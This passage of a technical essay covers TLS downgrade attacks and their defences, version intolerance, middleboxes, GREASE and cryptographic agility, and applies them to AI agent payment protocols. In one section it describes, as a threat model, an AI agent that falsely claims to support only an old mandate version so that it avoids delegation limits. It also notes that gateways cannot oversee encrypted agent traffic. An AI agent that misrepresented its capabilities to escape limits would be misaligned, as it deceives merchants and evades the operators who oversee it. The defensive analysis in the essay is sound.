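FREAK and Logjam succeeded because the server's signature covered too little. Adrian and colleagues note that adding the ciphersuite to the signed data would have prevented this family of attacks. TLS 1.3 goes further and has the server sign the entire transcript, including the client's original offer. An attacker who breaks a temporary key still can't forge this signature, because that requires the server's long-term key.

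The defence now depends on the signature, so the client must accept only sound signature algorithms and have the right public key for the server. The first of these requirements has failed too. Bhargavan's *no more downgrades* lists SLOTH, a January 2016 attack that moved connections from signatures based on SHA-256 to ones based on the broken hash function MD5.

The transcript must also be complete. In Draft 10 of TLS 1.3, a server could ask the client to retry with different Diffie-Hellman parameters, and the transcript hash restarted after that request. *Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols* (Bhargavan, Brzuska and colleagues, 2016) found that an attacker could exploit this to influence the choice of parameters, much as POODLE exploited the gap between a browser's connection attempts. Draft 11 continued the hash across the retry.

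### A marker in the server's random value

A better signature in TLS 1.3 can't protect a client that an attacker has forced back to TLS 1.2, where the old signature still applies. Bhargavan and colleagues therefore worked with the designers of TLS 1.3 on a marker that fits inside the old format. In the Draft 11 design, a server writes the newest version it supports into its random value, even when it has agreed to an older one. The server already signs that value in the older versions' Diffie-Hellman handshakes, so an attacker can't remove the marker there without invalidating the signature. A client that hasn't upgraded treats the value as an ordinary random number.

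If both sides support TLS 1.3 but the server has chosen 1.2, someone has interfered, and the client closes the connection. This check also detects a downgrade caused by the browser's fallback, because it uses the highest version the client supports, even if the client's latest offer was lower.

Both sides need the update. The server must also sign its random value, so the guarantee covers clients that use only Diffie-Hellman key exchange, not the plain RSA exchange, in which the server signs nothing. Under these conditions, Bhargavan and colleagues prove a limit on an attacker's chance of achieving a version downgrade over *n* sessions. With 24 random bytes left in the server's value, it is at most

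*n*²/2¹⁹³ + (chance of a hash collision) + (chance of a forged signature),

where the last two terms add up the chances for all the hash functions and signing keys in use. The first term allows for two server sessions that happen to pick the same random value. For a trillion sessions, or roughly 2⁴⁰, it is about 2⁻¹¹³, which is negligible. The strength of the temporary Diffie-Hellman key does not appear in the formula at all, so breaking that key in 70 seconds would not help the attacker to hide the downgrade.

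### Removing the weak option

All the defences described so far leave the weak option in place for those who still need it. Another defence is to remove it, which one side can often do alone. Disabling SSL 3.0 in either the client or the server stops POODLE completely. After Logjam, browsers began to reject short primes, which protected their users even on servers that hadn't changed. Adrian and colleagues advised clients to require primes of at least 1,024 bits and servers to use at least 2,048. Chrome dropped finite-field Diffie-Hellman altogether.

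Removing an old version cuts off anyone who supports nothing newer, which is why Möller and colleagues offered the fallback signal as well. Removal also has to be thorough. Browsers had stopped offering export RSA years before FREAK, but the code for it was still in their libraries and could still be triggered by a message that was never supposed to arrive. A later version of *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017) reports that OpenSSL's developers rewrote from scratch the part of their library that controls the order of messages, partly because of these findings.

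### What counts as a downgrade

Bhargavan and colleagues give a formal definition of what all these defences are trying to achieve. Each party has a configuration, which lists what it will accept and what it prefers. A function Nego takes the two configurations and returns the result that the parties would reach with no attacker present. A session has suffered a downgrade if it completes with some result *m*, its partner is a genuine session of the other party, and

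*m* ≠ Nego(client's configuration, server's configuration).

A protocol is downgrade resilient if an attacker has only a negligible chance of causing a downgrade. The definition also specifies which pairs of configurations should be protected, because some cannot be. If both parties accept an option that is insecure in every respect, signatures included, no cryptographic method can stop an attacker from making them use it.

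In a protocol with two versions, where version 2 is stronger and both parties prefer it, Nego picks the highest version that both accept.

| Client accepts | Server accepts | Nego |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 only | 1 |
| 1 only | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 1 only | 2 only | no connection |

Suppose both parties accept both versions, and an attacker deletes "2" from the client's offer. The server receives the offer an old client would send, so it chooses 1. The client then receives the answer an old server would give. Both cases match legitimate rows of the table, so neither party has reason to abort. If the server signs only its choice, the session completes with version 1 when Nego gives 2, which is a downgrade.

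If the server signs the offer it received as well as its choice, the client detects that the signed offer, "1 only", differs from the "1 and 2" it sent, and refuses the connection. A marker also lets the client detect the attack. A server that supports version 2 writes "2" into its signed random value, which shows the client that the server chose version 1 despite supporting version 2. A server that supports only version 1 writes no marker, and the client continues.

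Bhargavan and colleagues applied the definition to four families of protocols. SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines, passed when clients log in with public keys, because both sides sign every message that affects the choice. TLS up to version 1.2 failed in general, and so did IKE version 2, where the server signs its own choice but not the client's offer. Smyslov's IETF draft, *Downgrade Prevention for the Internet Key Exchange Protocol Version 2 (IKEv2)*, proposes a fix. In ZRTP, a protocol for encrypted calls, callers compare a short code to detect tampering, but the designers left the version numbers out of the code's calculation.

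Downgrade resilience makes it less risky to keep supporting an old version, because an attacker on the network can no longer choose which version the parties use. Bhargavan and colleagues prove that if a protocol is downgrade resilient for two parties' configurations, supporting a weak option does not harm them as long as they would never choose it on their own. A server can then keep version 1 for old clients without exposing new ones.

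### When an endpoint wants the weaker version

That result is about two honest parties and an attacker between them. Bhargavan and colleagues studied key exchange and did not consider oversight of AI agents, so what follows is an inference from their definition.

A merchant might accept two versions of a mandate format, of which only version 2 can limit delegation. An agent's software supports both, but to avoid the limit, the agent tells the merchant that it supports only version 1, as in the third row of the table. Nego gives version 1 and the session completes with it, so by the definition no downgrade has occurred. Even if the parties sign the whole transcript with the best algorithms available, every signature will be valid, because nobody altered anything.

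The same reasoning applies to an operator who keeps issuing an old format to avoid a disclosure that the new one requires. A signature over the transcript proves what a party offered, but not what it could have offered. The fallback signal and the TLS 1.3 marker have the same limit because both depend on the client's cooperation. A client that wants the older version can leave out the signal when it retries and ignore the marker.

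Only the merchant's own minimum accepted version changes the outcome. If the merchant accepts only version 2, the last row applies, and the agent must either use version 2 or go without the sale. The merchant can set a separate minimum for each operator, as a token verifier does with its lists of algorithms.

Signed transcripts can still help afterwards. If an agent offered both versions to one merchant and only version 1 to another on the same day, an auditor who has both records can ask why. The standard for IKE version 2 similarly says that a program capable of version 2 should log every time it ends up using version 1. But someone has to collect and compare the records, and by then the purchase has gone through. At the time of sale, a merchant can't tell a dishonest agent's offer of "version 1 only" from that of an honest agent that hasn't upgraded, so the merchant can't refuse dishonest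 agents without also refusing honest ones.

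## Why new TLS versions failed to deploy and old ones stayed

A merchant that raises the minimum accepted version will turn away more honest agents if people upgrade slowly, as they have on the web. New versions of TLS failed on servers and network equipment that could not handle them, and old versions stayed in use for years after researchers had published attacks on them.

| Version | Published | Retired by the IETF |
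|---|---|---|
| SSL 3.0 | 1996 | June 2015 (RFC 7568) |
| TLS 1.0 | 1999 | March 2021 (RFC 8996) |
| TLS 1.1 | 2006 | March 2021 (RFC 8996) |
| TLS 1.2 | 2008 | No, though TLS 1.3 replaced it in 2018 |
| TLS 1.3 | 2018 | No |

The IETF retired SSL 3.0 after 19 years and TLS 1.0 after 22. Website owners had had 13 years to move to TLS 1.2 when the IETF published *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (2021), whose abstract calls this "sufficient time to transition". The document also withdrew the fallback signal, one of the defences against POODLE.

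The current standard, Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026), forbids TLS 1.0 and 1.1. The status of TLS 1.2 is less clear, because the standard makes the TLS 1.2 specification obsolete but still sets new requirements for software that uses it.

### A simple rule that many servers got wrong

In TLS 1.2 and earlier, the client sends the number of its newest version. The server answers with the lower of that number and its own newest:

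version = min(client's newest, server's newest)

Each version number is a pair of bytes that continues SSL's numbering, so SSL 3.0 is (3,0), TLS 1.0 is (3,1) and TLS 1.2 is (3,3). If a future client sends (3,8) to a TLS 1.2 server, the server only has to answer (3,3), and the two then use TLS 1.2. The server can do this without knowing what (3,8) means.

Many servers returned an error or closed the connection when a client offered a TLS version newer than their own, instead of agreeing on an older one. Sullivan explained in *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet* (2017) that a server with this fault works perfectly until it receives such an offer, so its developers get no sign of the mistake. By the time a new version is released, the faulty code is already in use and may take years to replace. In ImperialViolet's *Cryptographic Agility* (2016), notes from a talk at a National Academies forum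 on cyber resilience, Langley wrote of version negotiation that bugs had "rusted it in place".

In 2011, three years after TLS 1.2 appeared, Ristic described server support for TLS 1.1 and 1.2 as "virtually non-existent" in *TLS 1.1/1.2 support*. Windows 7 included both versions, but Microsoft left them switched off. Larry Seltzer noted in the same email thread that Microsoft did this because many older servers answered them with a fatal error.

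Browser makers could let the affected sites break, wait for their owners to repair them, or retry the connection with an older protocol version. Most chose to retry, which the POODLE attack exploited. Firefox stopped retrying in 2015 and Chrome in 2016, after most of the faulty sites had fixed their servers. Langley estimated that it had taken about 15 years for browsers to be able to do without a workaround, and predicted that TLS 1.3 would make one necessary again.

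Servers failed again when offered TLS 1.3. Qualys' *TLS Version Intolerance in SSL Pulse* (2016) reported that 3.2% of about 150,000 popular websites could not handle the offer in July 2016. At an earlier peak, about 12% had failed on TLS 1.3 and more than 60% on a hypothetical TLS 2.

Most of the fall from that peak happened in May 2015, mainly because Qualys changed its test rather than because servers improved. Every TLS message carries a second version number in its outer wrapper, called the record layer. Qualys had been raising both numbers in its tests, and the one on the wrapper caused most of the failures. Nobody needed that number, so the designers of TLS 1.3 fixed it at the value for TLS 1.0, and Qualys updated its test to match.

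### The version number moves to an extension

David Benjamin, who worked on Chrome, proposed the same treatment for the main version number. From Draft 16 on, a TLS 1.3 client puts (3,3) in the old field, as a TLS 1.2 client would, and uses a new extension to list the versions it supports. A server that knows the extension picks a version from the list. An older server ignores the extension and answers with TLS 1.2.

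This depended on old servers ignoring an extension they had never seen. Most did, which Langley explains by how regularly servers met unfamiliar extensions. Designers had defined 25 to 30 extensions, but only three or four TLS versions, released years apart. Even so, some servers depended on the order of the extensions, and at least one broke if the last extension was empty.

Sullivan calls the old version field "unrecoverably burnt" because future versions probably can't use it without breaking many connections. Every handshake still includes the field, with a fixed value.

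### Middleboxes

A middlebox is a network appliance between the client and the server, such as a company firewall that inspects encrypted traffic or an internet provider's filter that blocks certain sites. Some middleboxes decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again, while others only read the unencrypted parts. Both kinds need some code for TLS, and its developers often test it against the traffic they see on the network.

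In February 2017, Chrome and Firefox switched on TLS 1.3 for some users, some of whom could not reach any site with it, although TLS 1.2 worked. Google withdrew it from Chrome 56. TechTarget quoted Benjamin as explaining that the middleboxes were "still broken" but that Google now had a list of faulty products. The table gives the failure rates from *Preliminary data on Firefox TLS 1.3 Middlebox experiment* (Sullivan and Rescorla, 2017).

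| Trial | TLS 1.2 | TLS 1.3, Draft 18 | TLS 1.3 made to resemble TLS 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome to Gmail, early 2017 | 1.7% | 7.7% | not tested |
| Firefox to Cloudflare, early 2017 | 2.2% | 3.9% | not tested |
| Chrome, late 2017 | 1.4% | no figure | 1.2% |
| Firefox to Gmail, late 2017 | 1.58% | 2.91% | 1.63% |

The last row comes from the most careful of these trials. Rescorla's team had 160,809 copies of Firefox's beta version try all three variants in random order. Each browser made five attempts with each variant, and the team counted a failure only if all five failed. Draft 18 added between 1.22 and 1.43 percentage points of failures, while the difference between TLS 1.2 and the variant that resembled it could easily have been chance. (The counts for Draft 18 add up to more browsers than took part, probably because of a copying slip. The corrected failure rate would be 2.95%.)

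Rescorla's *Update on TLS 1.3 Middlebox Issues* (2017) reports extra connection failures with TLS 1.3 ranging from almost none at Facebook to about 1.5% for Firefox and 3.4% for Chrome. The companies had different mixes of mobile, home and office users, and they used different methods. They agreed that offering TLS 1.3 to a server that didn't support it was generally safe, and that the extra failures occurred when the server accepted.

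The server's acceptance looked unfamiliar because the designers had removed parts of the handshake that no longer did anything, including a session identifier, a compression field and a message called ChangeCipherSpec. These had been there since SSL 3.0, and some middleboxes required them. Draft 22 put them back, following an idea from Kyle Nekritz of Facebook. It also froze the version field in the server's reply, and neither change affected the cryptography.

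Rescorla's *More compatibility measurement results* reports a later Firefox trial of Draft 22 with and without the disguise. Outside China and Vietnam, 3.24% of browsers failed with the disguise, 3.45% without it and 3.25% with TLS 1.2. None of the differences was statistically significant.

### Faults that the disguise could not hide

Google enabled a version of Draft 22 for 95% of updated Chrome 63 users in December 2017. *Additional TLS 1.3 results from Chrome* (Benjamin, 2017) then named the products that still failed, which the Chrome team had previously declined to do.

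One was a Canon printer, the PIXMA MX492, which the team bought to confirm the problem. The printer's encryption library used extension number 40 for an experimental extension, and the TLS 1.3 drafts used the same number for the client's part of the key exchange. Benjamin suggested changing the number in the standard, since new extension numbers are plentiful and few people update their printers' software. The final standard uses 51.

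A failure in a Cisco Firepower appliance is more relevant to agent gateways. In one mode, the appliance decrypted traffic and opened its own connection to the server. It removed ciphersuites it didn't recognise from the client's offer but copied extensions it didn't recognise, including the new list of versions. It therefore offered the server TLS 1.3 even though it could not carry out a TLS 1.3 handshake.

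The same copying also caused false alarms from the marker that TLS 1.3 servers put in their random value to reveal a downgrade. Middleboxes that didn't support TLS 1.3 made two TLS 1.2 connections, one to the client and one to the server. Because its connection used TLS 1.2, the server added the marker. The middleboxes should have generated their own random value for the client, but some copied the server's, marker included. The client then treated the connection as a downgrade attack and closed it.

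Benjamin reported the fault to Cisco in December 2017, and Cisco released a fix the following August. Palo Alto Networks, whose products had the same fault, was still preparing a fix when *TLS 1.3 updates from Chrome* (Benjamin, 2018) announced that Chrome 70 would ship the final TLS 1.3 with this check temporarily disabled. The Finished messages still protected against downgrades, and when Chrome saw the marker, it waited for the server's Finished message before sending data.

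### Keeping extension points in use

Langley advised protocol designers to "have one joint and keep it well oiled", where a joint is any place a protocol can change. Designers sometimes build extra joints inside existing ones to prepare for the future, but these too have often stopped working from disuse by the time someone tries to use them. He recommended putting all extensibility in one place and exercising it, for example by defining dummy extensions every year and retiring old ones, or by having clients insert random values into lists.

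Benjamin turned the random values into a standard technique, GREASE, in *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (2020). The IETF reserves a set of numbers that will never have a meaning. For example, a client adds one of them to its list of ciphersuites, and a correct server ignores it. An intolerant server fails immediately, so its developers find the mistake "before it is widespread", in the words of the last IETF draft.

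The client can also put a meaningless number in the new list of versions. It could not safely do this with the old version field, where sending (3,9) would claim support for everything up to (3,9). A server that supported (3,5) would choose it, and the client would not know how to continue. Thomson and Pauly (2021) note this limit of greasing in *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms*. The new list got around the existing faults and also made it possible to look for new ones.

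More broadly, Thomson and Pauly recommend actually using extension points, and preferably making the protocol depend on them. An email program must read a message's header fields to deliver it, and it constantly receives fields it doesn't recognize, so new fields cause little trouble. They contrast this with a TLS extension that lets a client name the website it wants. Its designers allowed for several types of name but only ever defined one, the domain name. Software now handles other types so inconsistently that the designers have given up on adding any.

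These comparisons support the advice but don't prove it, since email and TLS differ in many other ways. Thomson and Pauly themselves give a counterexample in SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment. Its first version required software to discard any message with an unfamiliar version number, the software did so, and later versions had little trouble. A clear, simple rule was enough for SNMP but not for TLS, which also had one.

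According to Thomson and Pauly, GREASE has revealed faults in TLS, but nobody has established how well it works more generally. It tests only the part of the software that ignores unknown values, and it needs enough participants willing to accept some failed connections. Sullivan adds that its designers aimed it at servers, so middleboxes can still ossify. GREASE could not have revealed the Canon fault, because the printer failed specifically on the number 40 and would have passed a test with random reserved numbers.

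An ossified protocol can sometimes be made changeable again. Many DNS servers, which translate website names into network addresses, failed on an extension called EDNS, so developers made the software that queried them retry without it. In 2019, the major operators removed that workaround together on an agreed "flag day". This took extensive coordination, and most clients lost access to a small number of servers and the names they served.

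### Why removal is harder than addition

Langley explains much of this with what he calls the Law of the Internet, that "blame attaches to the last thing that changed". If Chrome updates and a website stops working, the user blames Chrome, even if the cause is a server that compares version numbers incorrectly. The rule applies more strongly to removing old versions than to adding new ones. Nobody notices when a browser adds TLS 1.3 and keeps TLS 1.2, provided the new version works, but removing TLS 1.0 is certain to cut off every site that supports nothing newer.

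Sullivan estimated in 2017 that a browser without TLS 1.0 would lock out around 10% of its users. Browsers had dropped SSL 3.0 quickly after POODLE because few sites depended on it. Server operators had less reason to hurry, and more than 10% of the sites in the Qualys survey still accepted SSL 3.0 in late 2017.

Delaying the removal of an old option by a year can bring new products that depend on it as fast as old ones disappear. Langley compares cryptographic options to a conveyor belt, with new ones going on at the front and old ones dropping off the end. Companies launch products that use options near the end of the belt, expecting them to work for years, and don't know that browser makers plan to remove those options sooner. Google requires support for the newest options when it certifies devices that connect to its services, but only a tiny share of those devices go through certification.

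The security company F5 Labs similarly found in its scans of popular websites that sites adopted new security features readily enough but were slow to remove old ones, as TechRadar's *Many of the world's top websites still support older, deprecated security protocols* reported in 2021.

### How much of the old remains

Kopriva (2024), in *Changes in SSL and TLS support in 2024*, used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to count addresses that answer on the standard port for encrypted web traffic. The total ranged from 124 to 166 million over the year. About 22% still supported TLS 1.0 and about the same share supported TLS 1.1, and neither figure had changed much since January. Based on those totals, roughly 27 to 37 million addresses still supported each version nearly four years after the IETF retired both.

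SSL 3.0 is slowly disappearing. The SANS Internet Storm Center found it on 7.2% of web servers in March 2021, and Kopriva found it on about 1.4% in 2024. In *Positive trends related to public IP ranges from the year 2025*, Kopriva (2025) counted a little over 1 million servers that still supported it, down from almost 2 million in January 2025. Another 145,000 or so still supported SSL 2.0, which was deprecated in March 2011, according to ExtraHop's *Deprecated SSL/TLS Versions*.

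Old versions appear much rarer in a survey of the most popular sites. Helme (2026), in *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*, recorded 576,464 sites on TLS 1.3, 70,395 on TLS 1.2, none on TLS 1.1 and 106 on TLS 1.0. But Helme appears to have recorded the version that each site chose when a modern client connected, so a site that prefers TLS 1.3 and still accepts TLS 1.0 would count only under TLS 1.3. Kopriva's figures include such sites, along with home routers and other devices that a survey of popular sites would leave out.

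An attacker looking for a weaker option cares more about what a server still accepts than what it prefers. The Storm Center considered the remaining support for TLS 1.0 and 1.1 a fairly small problem, because most browsers would not use those versions unless someone configured them to. That reasoning depends on browsers setting their own minimum version, so it would not reassure a merchant whose customers' agents choose what to offer.

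The next removal, that of TLS 1.2, has already begun. How's My SSL?'s *TLS 1.3, 1.2, and post-quantum ranking changes* (2026) announced that the service, which tests browsers and other clients, would rate TLS 1.2 connections "Improvable" from 14 June 2026 and "Bad" from 14 December. The same ratings apply to TLS 1.3 connections without post-quantum key agreement, which is meant to withstand quantum computers and is available only in TLS 1.3. Helme found post-quantum key agreement on 358,115 sites, about 44% of those that responded. Most of their owners had done nothing to get it, because Cloudflare and Google had turned it on by default for the sites behind their services.

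### Conditions that agent protocols share

None of these measurements covers AI agents, so the comparison from here on is an inference. Agent traffic also passes through intermediaries, such as gateways that log or block tool calls and protocol bridges like the one Zheng and Zhang modelled. The closest precedent in Thomson and Pauly's account is SIP, which sets up internet phone calls. Many SIP intermediaries don't pass on fields they don't recognise, so a new feature stays unavailable until someone updates those intermediaries.

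An agent gateway that rebuilds messages from the fields it knows would have the same effect. If it dropped a new restriction from a signed mandate, the merchant would notice because the signature would no longer verify. But the gateway could drop a new field from an unsigned agent card without anyone noticing.

Thomson and Pauly suggest encryption as a way to keep intermediaries from interfering with a protocol's evolution. That works when nobody needs the intermediary. But a company may install a gateway to oversee its agents, and the gateway can't oversee agents whose traffic it can't read.

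Agent protocols also have many independent implementations, which gives developers many chances to make the same mistake, as they did with JSON Web Tokens. GREASE would help with fields that a verifier may ignore, but it would not suit the constraints in an AP2 mandate. A merchant must treat an unknown constraint as failed, so a meaningless one would block an honest purchase. Developers could instead send meaningless constraints in test purchases and confirm that the merchant refuses them.

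### Conditions that differ

Agent protocols change far more often than TLS, which went ten years between versions 1.2 and 1.3. A2A dates from April 2025, and its cards already distinguish version 0.3 from 1.0. Software that encounters new version numbers this often is less likely to fail on the next one, and its developers are probably still around to fix it if it does. But each release also adds an old version that someone may keep accepting. The pace may also slow, as it did early in the history of TLS, when version 1.0 came three years after SSL 3.0 but version 1.1 took another seven.

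Developers can also have AI agents rewrite faulty software quickly, which might have shortened the eight months Cisco took to release its fix. Faster rewriting would have helped owners of Canon printers less, because they still had to install a fix. It should help most with agent services that a few large companies host and update themselves, as Cloudflare did for its customers' websites, and least with gateways that each customer installs and maintains.

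## Menus of algorithms versus fixed versions

Some protocols have a menu, which offers several algorithms for each job, with an identifier specifying which one the recipient should use. TLS 1.2 has a menu, so when researchers break one of its ciphers, a website owner can switch that cipher off and keep using the same version. A fixed-suite version permits exactly one set of algorithms, so changing an algorithm means changing the version. Signed agent cards and AP2 mandates inherit a menu from the JOSE standards, though their designers could still replace it with fixed versions.

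### The case for a menu

Cryptographic algorithms weaken with age, and nobody can predict how fast. Russ Housley wrote RFC 7696, the IETF's 2015 guidelines on changing algorithms, and explained it at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Standards and Security Implications*. He wanted developers to write modular code that can accept a new algorithm. He also wanted them to have a way to tell whether the new algorithm has reached everyone, which many protocols lack. RFC 7696 recommends choosing two algorithms for everyone to implement, so that the second is already in place if the first fails.

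Replacing algorithms has taken so long in the past that waiting for an attack before starting looks unwise. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of Triple DES, a cipher meant as a stopgap. NIST standardised its successor, AES, in 2001 but did not disallow Triple DES until 2024. In 2005, researchers found that SHA-1 was weaker than intended, and the next year NIST urged federal agencies to stop relying on SHA-1 signatures by the end of 2010. NIST now recommends finishing the move away from SHA-1 by the end of 2030.

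Users also differ in which algorithms they can use. Russian rules required banks to use a national family of algorithms called GOST, which TLS did not support, so Russians could not bank online. Housley, then one of the IETF's two security directors, agreed to work on the problem. He thought that if he refused, someone would probably build a separate and flawed version of TLS. A national regulator could similarly require an agent payment protocol to use national algorithms.

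A menu can also provide a quick defence, but only if it includes a secure option. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, gave two examples in the National Academies' *Engineering at Scale and User Implications*. When the CRIME attack exploited TLS's optional compression, server operators contained it by turning compression off. After an earlier attack called BEAST, most users switched to a cipher called RC4, which later proved insecure as well.

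### The case for fixed versions

Langley argued at the same workshop that every extra option adds code and bugs, and leaves researchers less time to examine each option. TLS's designers had defined more than 25 shared-key ciphers and taken each through the IETF's process, but only nine were in use. Langley disagreed with Housley about national ciphers, calling them "all cost and no benefit".

Paragon Initiative Enterprises, the company behind PASETO, argues that most cryptographic failures come from how developers combine algorithms, not from the algorithms themselves. A developer using PASETO chooses a version and one of two purposes, "local" or "public", and the version determines everything else. WireGuard, a program for private networks, goes further and uses the same algorithms for every connection, including X25519 for key exchange. If someone breaks one of these algorithms, WireGuard's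 developers will have to publish a new protocol.

Fixed versions are easier to review than menus because they allow far fewer combinations. Suppose a format has four independent slots (a signature, a hash function, a key exchange and a cipher) with five options in each. It allows 5⁴ = 625 combinations, which nobody is likely to study, whereas an expert can thoroughly study the three suites in three fixed versions. If one option in each slot turns out to be weak, only 4⁴ = 256 of the 625 combinations avoid all the weak ones, and the other 369 (59%) contain at least one.

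Green added that TLS had become too complex for researchers to prove secure by hand. In 2014 they used computers to prove that TLS is secure if the client and server support only secure algorithms. Its designers had assumed that only the algorithms the two had in common needed to be secure.

The figure of 625 overstates the difference for a careful verifier. An allowlist with one option per slot accepts a single combination, just as a fixed version would. But the code for the unused options remains, and FREAK attacked such code. Designers can also put approved combinations on the menu instead of separate parts. Housley's reason for doing so was that parts chosen one by one can look reasonable together and still be insecure.

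Three fixed versions are not necessarily independent either. If all three use SHA-256, one attack on SHA-256 could defeat them all.

### What a fixed version leaves undecided

Paragon Initiative Enterprises says that if version 1 has a vulnerability, a system can simply move to version 2. It adds that a downgrade attack might be impossible, because an attacker can't be sure that the system implements version 1. That is true only after the system's owner has removed version 1, so each owner still has to decide which versions to accept.

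A version number can cause the same trouble as an algorithm identifier if the verifier reads it from the token and runs whichever checks it specifies, as early JWT libraries did with "alg".

Green doubted that designers could avoid agility. If they don't build it in, he said, "other people do it for us", and do it dangerously. His example was browsers' fallback to older versions of TLS, which the POODLE attack exploited. The same could happen with a fixed-suite agent protocol if developers write their own retry code to reach customers who haven't upgraded.

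Fixed versions can slow upgrades when one version number covers several features. Suppose version 2 of a mandate format replaces the signature algorithm and also adds compulsory delegation limits. A merchant who needs only the new signature algorithm must rewrite the code that reads the limits before switching. Designers can avoid this by numbering the cryptographic suite separately from the data format, so that a merchant can change the signature algorithm without changing the data fields.

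### Three meanings of "agility"

Paragon Initiative Enterprises defines cipher agility as choosing algorithms at run time and considers it harmful, while Barker and colleagues call cryptographic agility a key practice. They disagree partly about what the word means. In a protocol, agility means parties can agree on another algorithm without a new version of the protocol. In software, it means a developer can replace an algorithm without rebuilding the application. In an organisation, it means staff can find every use of an algorithm and change it without serious disruption.

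A fixed-suite version gives up only agility on the wire. It depends heavily on the other two kinds of agility because its users can change algorithms only by installing a new version. Barker and colleagues also count the ability to stop using vulnerable algorithms as part of agility, in both protocols and computing systems, so a server that supports 30 ciphers but can't safely drop any of them isn't agile by their definition.

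The software kind is often missing. *An Assessment Framework for Application-Level Cryptographic Agility* (Rameshan and Messmer, 2026) describes a program that signs audit log entries with RSA. With an older style of library, one line of code can fix six settings, including the algorithm, the hash function and the length of a random value called a salt. To replace RSA with a newer scheme, a developer must find and rewrite every such line. The work grows roughly with the number of these lines times the number of settings that differ.

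Rameshan and Messmer rated six widely used cryptographic tools on seven scales. Three measure how much information an application needs about the algorithm when using a key, the algorithm when creating one, and the software or hardware that performs the cryptographic operations. Two cover where the settings are stored and who controls them, and two measure whether a key can move to a new algorithm or a new provider. None of the six tools let an application request "a signing key" and leave the choice of algorithm to the system, could choose algorithms according to a policy, or had a dedicated operation for moving an existing key to another algorithm. HashiCorp's Vault, for example, can replace an elliptic-curve key with a new one of the same kind, but not with a post-quantum key.

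These ratings come from documentation and source code, so they show where the work lies but not how long a migration takes. Rameshan and Messmer outline one migration, from an elliptic-curve signature to a post-quantum one. In the least agile setup, staff find every place that creates keys, change the code, adjust its settings, make new keys, re-sign existing data and retire the old keys. In the most agile setup, an administrator changes a policy and converts the keys, and the system then uses the new algorithm. Old signatures can still be verified, which leaves time to replace them.

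If a policy treats all signature schemes as interchangeable, automatic replacement could give an AP2 merchant a deterministic scheme and expose the hidden shopping basket. Rameshan and Messmer warn against grouping algorithms too broadly because some need different inputs. For AP2, a group of interchangeable schemes would also have to exclude deterministic ones.

Rewriting software quickly is also risky. David McGrew of Cisco examined the publicly catalogued flaws in OpenSSL from 2002 to 2016 and found that most were implementation errors. According to the National Academies, he also found that developers had introduced "a horrifying number" of the flaws while fixing earlier ones. He still considered the ability to replace faulty software the most important kind of agility.

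### What the AI-found attacks broke

The move to post-quantum cryptography tests both designs because it replaces every public-key algorithm in common use. A large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. NIST's main replacements are ML-KEM for key exchange and ML-DSA for signatures. In the second half of 2026, AI models also found several weaknesses by mathematical analysis.

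| Finding | Made public | What it affects | Danger to systems in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK | 28 July | A proposed post-quantum signature scheme | None |
| Attack on reduced AES | 28 July | AES with some of its rounds removed | None |
| Quantum algorithm for lattices | 30 November | Some structured-lattice problems | None at present |
| Undisclosed findings | 2 December | Some cryptography in use, not named | No "immediate and widespread threat" |

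The first two results appeared in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The attack on HAWK significantly weakened the scheme, which was designed to withstand quantum computers.

The November result concerns the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and some problems about lattices seem hard even for quantum computers. The NIST standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes them more efficient. Anthropic's new quantum algorithm exploits that structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives its running time, leaving out smaller factors, as

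*n*^(poly(*k*) · log *n*),

where *n* is the size of each structured component, *k* is the number of components and poly(*k*) is some polynomial in *k*. This grows much more slowly with *n* than an exponential does. For comparison, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises 2ⁿ from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹², but raises *n*^(log₂ *n*) only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹.

Those figures illustrate the growth, not the number of operations the attack needs, which has a far larger exponent. The group of cryptographers estimated that breaking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than earlier attacks. The new algorithm also gains most when *n* grows, but both standards keep *n* at 256 and reach higher security levels by increasing *k*. The group expected the attack to improve soon but did not know whether improvements would ever threaten the standards.

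Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised organisations already using these standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake made while rushing to change keys or ciphers was the greater danger. NIST (2026) assessed the research and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that people have often confused the undisclosed findings with the lattice papers. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported a statement by three US government bodies that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement that these weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics. The companies named no algorithms, but said that the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated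 to the lattice papers.

Outsiders have had to guess which algorithms the government meant. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) inferred from the government's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts believed, while RSA might still serve as a stopgap. Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company had been briefed, advised assuming that both were affected. According to Soghoian, the security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that P-256, one of these curves, was broken in the cryptographers' sense, which is looser than the everyday one. Nobody with direct knowledge has publicly confirmed any of this.

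If Valsorda is right, Ed25519 is among the weakened algorithms, and an issuer that had recently moved its tokens from RS256 to the more modern Ed25519 would have moved to the weaker of the two.

### If the only suite had failed

WireGuard would face this problem because X25519 uses one of the curves that Valsorda suspects. WireGuard users could not switch to another key exchange in the settings, so they would have to wait for a new protocol and install it at both ends of every connection.

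The same would be true of a mandate format whose only version used Ed25519. Recovery would take five steps:

1. The format's designers choose a new signature algorithm and publish version 2.
2. Developers add it to wallets, agents and merchants' software.
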